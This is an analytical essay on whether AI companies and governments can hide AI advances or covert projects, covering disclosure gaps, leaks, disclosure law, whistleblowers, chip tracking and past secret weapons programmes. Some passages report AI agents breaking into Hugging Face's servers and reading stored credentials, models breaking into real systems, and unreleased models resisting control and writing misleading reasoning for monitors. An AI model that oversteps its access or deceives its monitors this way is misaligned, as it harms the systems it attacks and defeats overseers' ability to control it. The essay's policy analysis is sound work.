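The argument might hold if theft became almost immediate. A model that costs $1 billion to develop and earns $250 million a month until rivals match it would pay for itself in four months. Investors would still fund it if theft cut its exclusive period from ten months to six, but not if theft cut it to three. Governments might be more sensitive to theft than investors, because a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage loses that advantage when a rival steals the system. But it could improve its security instead of giving up the project.

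Weak security also gives the most capable models to whoever is best at stealing them. Even if it made the leading developer invest less, it would add a competitor that had not done the safety work and might not understand it.

### Evidence that secrecy buys a usable lead

Evaluators inside the companies could record when each model first reached a given level of ability, when the company released it, and when a rival caught up. Researchers could then compare how long rivals took to match similar abilities when the developer published its methods and when it kept them secret. If rivals took several months longer when the methods were secret, that would be good evidence that withholding them works. The comparison would have to account for how hard each ability was to develop, since companies probably guard their hardest discoveries most closely.

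The new defences against distillation offer another test, although the rules on chips tightened at about the same time. Z.AI has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, while DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei. If both companies fall further behind by a similar amount, the defences are the more likely explanation. If only the companies that relied on rented chips fall further behind, the chip rules probably matter more.

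Companies could also measure their own leaks by putting a unique, harmless false detail in each copy of an internal document, then looking for those details in competitors' papers and published code. A match would show that a secret had leaked and which copy it came from. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that nothing had leaked, because a careful thief would test a method before using it and might never publish the result.

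A company can use its lead for safety work only if the lead will last longer than the work and the company knows that it will. To pause for six months, it would need good evidence that its closest rival was more than six months behind its own unreleased models and that nobody had copied the weights. Public benchmarks cannot provide evidence of either, because a rival may have better models in private and a thief has no reason to reveal a stolen one.

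## Can a company hide how far its AI has advanced?

A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI can hide how good its best models are by not releasing them, though it can't hide that it builds AI. This matters more the longer the secret lasts, because a government that hears of an advance after a month can still respond to it, but after a year it might be too late.

### From first use to announcement

In a 2025 AI Futures Project essay against secret AGI, Kokotajlo guessed that developers typically have a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. Two older cases roughly fit that range. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months.

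In the cases from 2026, the delay before disclosure was shorter. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model in a publicly searchable data store, and the company confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet. Anthropic published detailed test results on 7 April, six weeks after staff started using the model.

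In mid-August, Anthropic revealed Model 2, an unreleased model that it ranked above Mythos 5 in its risk report. The report covered events up to 15 July, so the model had existed for at least a month before Anthropic revealed it.

OpenAI did not choose when to reveal its hidden model. Its agents attacked Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July, and Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Tom's Hardware. It later said that a research prototype it had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

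| Model | Existed by | Public by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 30 days or more |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 30 days or more |
| OpenAI's research prototype | 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 10 days or more |

The three recent gaps are minimums, because a model gains most of its abilities during training, before staff start using it or it attacks anyone. The table also leaves out every model that is still secret. If a company revealed half of its advances after two months and the other half after two years, someone who looked at just the past year's advances would see only two-month gaps.

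Buck reached a similar figure by asking himself how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would by joining a leading AI company. He guessed two and a half months, and staff he asked gave similar answers. He thinks competition has shortened the gap, since a company that holds back a good model for seven months now risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. He expects the gap to widen again if one company gets far enough ahead that it no longer worries about this.

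If AI sped up research, a company could hide a large advance by keeping its progress secret for even a short time. If research went ten times faster, for example, six weeks of secrecy would put the company ahead of what the public knew by about fourteen months of progress at today's pace.

Companies have sometimes taken longer to reveal mistakes. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, it failed to run them on its contractors' conversations with the models. The public learned of this in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

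### The argument for a secret intelligence explosion

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could keep even an intelligence explosion secret, and might want to. It describes this as somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

The essayist gives two motives for secrecy that Kokotajlo also described: rivals would race harder if they knew, and a public backlash might lead regulators to stop the work. The essayist adds that a company might fear that the government would nationalise it to get control of the technology. A government that knew might also want secrecy, to keep the system out of an adversary's hands.

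Today a company has to show what its models can do to win customers, but the essayist expects this pressure to weaken. Once a model can do AI research, its most valuable use may be to build the next model, and the company doesn't need customers for that.

The essay's most distinctive claim is that fewer people could reveal an intelligence explosion if AI systems did most of the research, because a small group of scientists could direct thousands of these systems. People who think a company could never hide an intelligence explosion usually assume that hundreds of employees would have to know.

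Suppose each person who knows the secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any month. If a thousand people know, at least one of them will almost certainly leak it within six months. If only thirty know, the chance of a leak in that time is about 16%.

Current practice looks more like wide internal use than restriction to a small group. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work. As long as a company still has many employees, a model that makes all of them more productive is hard to restrict to, say, thirty people, and doing so would waste much of its value.

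AI workers can also give a secret away without meaning to. The public learned of OpenAI's research prototype from the attack on Hugging Face, not from a leak by anyone at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. A company that relied on thousands of such agents to keep a secret would need better control over them than OpenAI had.

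### Customers, investors, spies and buildings

The essayist lists other obstacles but thinks none is decisive. One is that powerful models might have to learn from large numbers of customers. If so, the company would have to offer them an up-to-date model, which outsiders could test. Kokotajlo agrees that this would make concealment difficult. But if models can learn mostly from problems whose answers a computer can check, as R1 did, a company could sell a weaker model and keep the best one for itself.

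Customers would then notice only that each new public model was a bigger improvement than the last. The essayist expects progress to look smooth inside the company and uneven outside it. An unusually large jump would be a sign of hidden progress, but it would come too late to warn anyone about the model that caused it.

A commenter on the essay doubted that a secret intelligence explosion would pay for itself, because cheaper models can do much of the work of expensive ones. They added that if only one or two companies could attempt it, governments would know which companies to watch.

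Investors would want some idea of what they were paying for. The essayist puts the cost of an intelligence explosion anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion and uses $10 billion to $100 billion as a working guess. Private investors have funded projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel at about $21 billion in today's money. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round in 2025. Those investors could see a popular product, but a company could keep selling one while hiding a more advanced model.

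Investors have since become a bigger obstacle to concealment, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. American law does not require a listed company to announce every advance, but it forbids the company to mislead shareholders about anything important to the shares' value. A company selling shares also has a reason to show what it can do. In August, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, a warning from OpenAI also served to advertise its Astra model. OpenAI told reporters that it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

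Foreign intelligence services might discover a company's progress whatever it did to hide it, which is one reason Kokotajlo thinks companies exaggerate the harm of disclosure. But those services would have no reason to tell anyone except their own governments. If Harris and Harris are right about how thoroughly China has penetrated the American laboratories, the Chinese government could learn of an intelligence explosion before Congress did.

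Data centres are the most visible obstacle to concealment, since one site can cover many football fields. But a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs AIs doing research, and companies would have built most of them before the intelligence explosion began. Outsiders would have to estimate how much computing power a company had left after serving its customers. If a company owned a million H100-equivalents and analysts thought its customers used 600,000, give or take a third, between 200,000 and 600,000 would be left for everything else. Analysts could not tell from that estimate whether the company was training its next model in the ordinary way or running an enormous AI workforce.

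### The unreleased models of November 2026

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The models' progress in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had shocked the people who built them, though the models had not surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Sources said they were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

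Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Others discussed keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built on them. That would make the gap between public and private models permanent and give outsiders less chance to study the models behind the products.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In these replies, neither company denied having stronger models than it sold, and Anthropic had already disclosed one.

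Facts like these reached the press within weeks or months, which is good evidence that neither company can keep a strong model's existence secret for long under present conditions. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios. Many employees use the models, and the companies like to announce what the models achieve. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unreleased Claude's progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and said the company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

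The proof came about three months later. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on it with Claude, asked Dario Amodei on a Sunday night about making it public and posted it that Friday. He admitted the timing was "horrible" but wrote that he could not live with waiting any longer, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. Scientists want credit for great discoveries, so a company that hides a system capable of making them has to keep its own staff from publishing.

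These cases are weaker evidence about whether a company determined to hide an intelligence explosion would succeed, because such a company would behave differently. The report of the November leak also gave no test scores for the hidden models and no dates for when the companies had built them, so readers learned that the models were far ahead of the public ones but not by how many months.

Even an honest company can make its lead look large or small by choosing which measure to publish. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compared two of Anthropic's measures of Model 2. On an index that combines many benchmarks, it was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The second measure matters more for an intelligence explosion, but a company could truthfully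 publish only the first. Anthropic also said that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements between models, so the company may not know exactly how far its AI has advanced.

### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53 is the strongest American law on the subject. Besides requiring the public framework and confidential summaries described earlier, it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions.

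According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires companies to disclose anything specific about how far they have automated their research, and neither would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Companies' summaries of internal risk are due in California about every three months, so a company could use a new model for most of that time before officials heard about it. A summary may also include little about capability, especially if the company thinks a very capable model is safe.

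The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to assess the most serious risks of their strongest models and to send the EU's AI Office a report before they put such a model on the European market. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

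These fines are much larger than California's, but the Act mainly covers models on the market. Under its preamble, a model used purely for internal processes does not count as on the market if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for a model it uses only for research. Regulators could answer that the research is essential to the products it leads to, but they would first have to know the model existed. The public would normally see at most a summary of the reports.

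Congress is considering broader rules. IFP describes three bills:

- The FRONTIER Act would require companies to explain publicly how they decide to use a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on the risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can greatly speed up AI research.
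- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would strengthen protection for employees who report security flaws, breaches of the law or dangers to the public.

The second bill comes closest to requiring a company to reveal an intelligence explosion, though the word "unprompted" could exclude a model that speeds up research only when its developers ask.

IFP proposes that companies publish figures that would make hidden progress much easier to see. These include the difference in test scores between internal and public models, how companies divide computing power between customers and research, how often people review the work that AI systems do, and changes in the number of human researchers. Analysts would then know the division of computing power, which they had to guess in the example above.

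But IFP wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily, and would legally require only information about how they manage risks, such as incident reports. It argues that the leading developers in the United States and China already know much of the technical information. That is a good reason to publish it, but a company that wanted to hide an intelligence explosion could decline. A legal duty to give the figures to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would be harder to avoid and would reveal less to competitors. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies, where they could check such figures.

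When the law doesn't require a company to disclose information, politicians have to ask for it. In August Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In a later letter, his office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or how close one model had come to obtaining money. A single member of Congress can't compel a company to answer, although a committee can issue a subpoena.

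A legal duty to disclose would not have revealed those three incidents sooner, because Anthropic did not know about them until it searched its old records after OpenAI's disclosure. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for voluntarily revealing so much, but he sees its failure to notice the incidents earlier as a reason to doubt that it would notice if its models went badly wrong.

### Employees who want to warn the public

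Employees are often the first to know about an advance, and the law protects some of those who report one. SB 53 covers staff who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that AI had taken over most of the company's research might not qualify. A large advance is also not in itself dangerous or illegal, so an employee who thought the public ought to know about a safe but very powerful model would have little protection.

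*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger protections for staff who raise safety concerns in an AGI project run by the American government, and companies could copy some of them. Staff could take a concern to a body that must resolve it, and a representative could argue the case for them so that they stayed anonymous. Whistleblowers outside that process would need only a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely to be protected. The present rule for federal contractors requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to provide for a risk that nobody has seen before.

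Protecting people who speak out doesn't make others believe their warnings. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Another researcher, Marks, added that senior employees were the most worried. Both described their fears about where the companies were heading, so an outsider could accept that they were sincere and still not know what the companies had built.

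A post announcing that the intelligence explosion had begun would be easy to dismiss as hype, because people have exaggerated what AI can do for years. As a rough example, suppose people think there is a 2% chance that a company is hiding an enormous advance. If it is, there is a 50% chance that an employee will say so, and if it isn't, there is a 5% chance that somebody will say so anyway out of excitement or error. After one such warning, people should think there is only about a 17% chance that the company is hiding one. A second employee who had heard the same rumour would add very little evidence.

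If the employee brings evidence that would turn up in only one in 1,000 cases where nothing was hidden, the probability rises to 91%. Commenters on the secret-explosion essay said such evidence might include records of a model doing research by itself, the results of that research, and a large volume of internal correspondence about it. The essayist came to think that whistleblowers had a better chance of being believed than the essay had suggested. The essayist also advised employees to decide in advance what they would need to see before speaking out, what proof would convince others, and whom they would contact.

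The most convincing evidence of an AI's abilities is a result that is very hard to produce but easy to check. Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a version that a computer could verify. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked it on his own machine and knew of at least three other people who had done the same. None of them needed access to the model or had to trust Anthropic. The proof showed that an unreleased Claude could help solve a problem that had been open since 1859, but not how much of the work was Alpöge's.

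Most evidence of an intelligence explosion would be harder to publish. Publishing a new training method would prove the claim but also give the method to every competitor, and publishing a new way to break into computers would help criminals. An employee could show such evidence privately to a regulator, or to evaluators who already work inside the company. METR's staff at Anthropic could compare the employee's account with the company's records and tell the public whether it was true, without publishing the method.

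## Can a government hide a whole project?

A government can use methods to hide an AI project completely that no company can. It can keep the budget secret, close a town to visitors, forbid newspapers to mention the work and jail anyone who talks about it. Such a project would do the most harm if rival governments had agreed to slow AI development, because a country that secretly carried on could overtake those that kept the agreement. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make such an agreement in 2029. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would cheat if it could, and estimated how much compute China could divert to a covert project before the United States had clear proof.

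Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six largely independent ways to check that a country is keeping an agreement on AI:

- security features built into AI chips, which can log what the chips do;
- taps on the connections between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses;
- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers;
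- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The chip features, taps and sensors can monitor only chips that inspectors already know about, so finding a hidden site depends mainly on whistleblowers, interviewers and spies. Baker and colleagues say that countries could start using these human sources with little preparation. They add that nobody knows how well the sources would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. They consider satellite images and public records less robust supplements.

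### Power, heat and buildings

A large AI project needs a great deal of electricity. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, or about 150 with their servers and network. At that rate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project's middle estimate of what a Chinese diversion effort could obtain, would need about 2.25 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Almost all of it would turn into heat, and a site that removed the heat by evaporating water would use nearly a tonne of water every second.

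The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 each year, the same computing power would need about 0.55 gigawatts after three years and 0.13 after six, an ordinary amount for a large commercial data centre. But a project benefits from this only if it keeps getting new chips, because its existing chips will use as much power as before. An agreement that controls the supply of new chips would therefore also prevent a hidden site from cutting its electricity use without losing computing power.

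Satellites are good at spotting construction. Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the power of large data centres, partly by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. It also consults building permits and company announcements, which help confirm what a building is for, but a covert site would offer neither.

In July 2021 the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, announced that it had found a field in western China where crews were building what looked like about 110 missile silos. Work had begun less than five months earlier. Analysts recognised the site in images because its regular grid and the domed shelters over the holes matched those at other Chinese silo sites. A data centre has no such distinctive shape, because from above it is a long, low building with cooling equipment and an electricity supply, much like many factories.

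Heat is similarly ambiguous. A satellite with a thermal camera can show that a building is in use, but not what it is used for, since a large aluminium smelter can also draw more than a gigawatt. National electricity statistics would help even less. China uses more than 1,100 gigawatts on average, so a project that drew 2.25 gigawatts would add about 0.2%, far too little to notice. Local signs are more useful, since a new substation or power line leading to a building with no known owner gives analysts a reason to look more closely.

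A secret data centre also has to be told apart from many legitimate ones. Strider Technologies' *Joint Strider, SCSP Report Reveals PRC's Expansive, State-Directed Effort* (2025) reports that the company, which sells intelligence about foreign governments and firms, identified 207 AI data centres belonging to Chinese organisations, of which 106 were operating. A secret project could be running inside one of these buildings, so searching for unknown sites achieves little unless somebody also checks what is happening at the known ones.

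*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a LessWrong contributor who says he is not an expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Thermal images would then be much easier to interpret, because any large AI site that was still hot would be in breach. Once the data centres started up again, observers could learn very little from heat.

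People have also suggested that a country might put its data centres under the sea. Teague and colleagues conclude that this is a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, and that hidden sites on land are a greater concern. They still think the risk is large enough to justify developing ways to detect underwater sites.

### Counting chips

Tracking chips may work better than looking for buildings. In MIRI's catalogue of verification methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend monitoring both but expect chips to be the more reliable guide. One reason is that developers are getting better at training a single model across many sites, so inspectors may have to watch relatively small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. A site of that size is easy to miss from above, but inspectors may still be able to track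 its chips from the factory.

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory and trace older ones through the sales records of TSMC and Nvidia. They could then visit data centres, count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin such inspections immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

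Engineers could later reduce the need for visits by building chips that confirm their own location. A computer at a known place would send the chip a question, and the chip would sign its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer came back within a thousandth of a second, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometres of the computer. The method would fail if someone extracted the key, because they could then answer for the chip from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough.

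American export controls give some idea of how well governments can track chips today. Since October 2022 the United States has banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China obtained about 660,000 H100-equivalents this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

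Nearly 300,000 of these chips appear in indictments and press investigations. The cases range from six chips handled by a college student to about 80,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed most of them on to China. But in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived. Most of the allegations behind the 300,000 figure have not been proved in court, so it probably includes some chips that never reached China.

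Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first scaled up the known cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggled compute is detected. The result depends heavily on that share, and Epoch AI thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell. The middle estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close for such rough methods.

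C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half of one percent of the amount in the Supermicro case. These small shipments were visible in trade records, but a few large cases probably account for most of the chips, so missing one large case would distort an estimate of the total far more than missing dozens of small ones.

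The dealers in China are visible because selling smuggled chips is not illegal there and they want customers to find them. *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25. A government collecting chips for a secret project would not need to advertise, so Epoch AI's second method would not work on it, and the share of its chips that was discovered could be well below a quarter.

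Epoch AI's range is also a problem because its high estimate exceeds its low one by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly the size of the whole covert project that the AI Futures Project worries about. An analyst could therefore have a good estimate of China's total and still be unable to tell whether such a project existed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an apparently more precise check. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign computers, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that figure estimated how much compute China's AI industry was using and got 2.8 million. The colleague admits that they may both have been wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. Even if both estimates were within 20% of the truth, each could be off by more than half a million H100-equivalents.

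Some of the uncertainty exists because governments currently track chips loosely. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation, and that the office responsible for export controls track where American chips are sold. Such records would be most useful if they began before an agreement, because inspectors need to know how many chips a country had at the start and would have to reconstruct any unrecorded sales.

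Diverting 1.5 million H100-equivalents would also cost about $27 billion at the manufacturer's price, based on the servers in the Supermicro case, which were worth about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Smuggled chips often sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A big country can afford this, but payments of that size pass through banks and companies, so investigators can also try to trace the money.

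Observers would combine all these signs. Suppose that over several years a project's construction, electricity use, chip purchases and staff each have a 40% chance of exposing it. If the four chances are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 87%. In practice, the same security service protects all four, so the chances are linked. Suppose half of such services are good enough to cut each chance to 10%, and the other half are so poor that each chance is 70%. The average is still 40%, but the overall chance of exposure falls to 67%. Most projects that stay hidden will belong to the governments that are best at secrecy.

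### How much compute could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project made the most detailed public estimate of the size of a covert project. It assumed that the United States would carry out Plan A competently and that China would competently divert chips, starting a year before the agreement. It gave an 80% chance that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its middle estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

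Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, gives a seemingly different figure in his summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It says that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5%. The figures are consistent if the 1.5% is a cautious upper limit, since it nearly matches the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million, twice the middle estimate. One version of the scenario gives China's covert project only about 500,000.

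Rodriguez and Cox give another figure in their summary of a podcast interview about the plan, saying that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Much of the other 1% probably belongs to universities and small companies, which might be slow to report their chips but have no reason to conceal them.

Under all of these estimates, a covert project would have far less compute than the leading companies. This is the AI Futures Project's main reason for thinking the agreement could survive some cheating. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8.

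We can use this to compare projects of different sizes. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research. If five companies shared that half equally, each would have 20 million. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an all-out American national project could assemble about 27 million. Suppose one of the five companies could complete an intelligence explosion in a year if nobody restrained it, and that Larsen's relation holds for cuts of any size.

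| Covert project's share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Power needed at the H100's efficiency | Time to complete an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.3 GW | 36 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 0.75 GW | 18 years |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 2.25 GW | 7.5 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 4.2 GW | 4.6 years |

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculated that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the table, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents takes that long, but one with 1.5 million does not. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed than the table, but the table shows that the conclusion depends strongly on how much compute is diverted. It also depends on when the agreement is made, because a covert project would have less left to do if AI systems were already doing much of the research.

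The smuggled chips described earlier would not be enough by themselves. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.3% of the scenario's total in 2029. Most of these chips are probably in commercial data centres, where companies use them to train and run ordinary AI models, and many will have worn out or become obsolete by then. But smugglers moved them when governments were far less watchful than Plan A would require, and the quantity roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. If smuggling kept growing at anything like that rate until 2029, China could enter an agreement with several million H100-equivalents that no official record showed to be in the country.

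Larsen writes that many members of the modelling team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". The open questions he names include whether governments could soon do something that would make covert projects much harder, and whether they could tell early on whether model weights were still vulnerable to theft. A covert project with stolen weights would not have to train its own model and could use all its compute for research. Larsen also says that most of the doubt about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

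Better algorithms would let a small project do more with its chips. Under total research transparency, they would also spread to covert projects, which is another reason for Plan A to favour adding compute. A critic on LessWrong quantified the earlier worry that somebody might find a far more efficient algorithm. By one common estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of about a million billion calculations a second, which a single H100 can roughly match. If somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, a project with 1.5 million H100s might therefore match the computing power of more than a million brains.

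A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that sudden discoveries of algorithms that need far less compute than the leading systems use have been rare. The commenter would worry more if there were a reason to expect Plan A to make them more likely. This is a fair point about the past, but in the scenario millions of AI systems as capable as the best human experts would be doing research by the mid-2030s, and any of them might find such an algorithm.

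The phrase "unambiguous evidence" also leaves room for a good deal of suspicion. A covert project could stay within the AI Futures Project's range even if American analysts had noticed unexplained gaps in sales records, seen a building they could not identify and heard a rumour from an informant. How much this protects the project depends on what the Americans would do about evidence that fell short of proof.

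### How long past programmes stayed hidden

Governments have hidden large weapons programmes before, for very different lengths of time. Of the three programmes described below, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme stayed hidden the longest. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty banning such weapons. The next year it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines, and used it to develop weapons from diseases including plague and anthrax. According to its former deputy head, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

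Other governments had strong hints long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. The secret ended in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme to British intelligence. Russian president Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

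Biopreparat is strong evidence against the idea that large projects always leak. The previous section assumed that each person who knew a company's secret had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any month. At that rate, even a thousand people who understood Biopreparat's purpose would have leaked it about once a month, yet they seem to have kept it secret for sixteen years. Soviet citizens could not easily travel abroad, the security police watched them, and most staff knew only their own part of the work. A government today could copy much of this, though researchers used to travelling and publishing might resist.

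Syria hid a nuclear reactor for about six years. It began construction around 2001 in its eastern desert, with help from North Korea. American analysts found the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 they received interior photographs, obtained by Israeli intelligence, that showed a reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September, before it started operating.

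Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz stayed secret for only about two years after construction began. An Iranian opposition group revealed it in August 2002, possibly with information from a foreign intelligence service, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the following February. Iran kept building after the plant was exposed and was enriching uranium there by 2007, but under IAEA inspection.

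| Programme | Work began | Outsiders had firm evidence | Years hidden | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A senior scientist defected |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An opposition group made it public |

In all three cases the decisive evidence seems to have come from people rather than satellites. That supports Baker and colleagues' ranking of satellite images below whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Satellites still helped analysts check what informants told them and track the progress of construction.

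Three cases can give only a rough average. The programmes were hidden for a total of 24 years and were exposed three times, or once every eight years. If a covert AI project ran the same risk each year, it would have about a 71% chance of being exposed within ten years. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 18 years according to the table of project sizes, would have a 10% chance of staying hidden until it finished. That chance would be 39% with 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 56% with 2.8 million.

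A larger project would probably be easier to find, so its true chance would be lower than this. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because extra compute shortens the time the project has to stay secret. Stopping a diversion from growing from 500,000 to 1.5 million might therefore help more than searching better for the project afterwards.

The average also leaves out programmes that outsiders never fully exposed. South Africa built six nuclear bombs. Other governments had long suspected this, but the public learned for certain only in 1993, when the president announced that the country had already dismantled them. If other governments have kept similar programmes secret to this day, the real rate of exposure is lower than one in eight years.

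An AI project would be harder to hide than these programmes in some ways and easier in others. A biological weapons programme needs only laboratories and fermenters, which ordinary drug companies also use, while an AI project needs huge numbers of chips from a handful of factories. That makes AI easier to trace than Biopreparat was. Uranium enrichment plants and plutonium reactors have few other uses, so inspectors who find an undeclared one have found a violation. But inspectors who enter a data centre may see the same racks of machines whether it runs a bank's software or trains a forbidden model.

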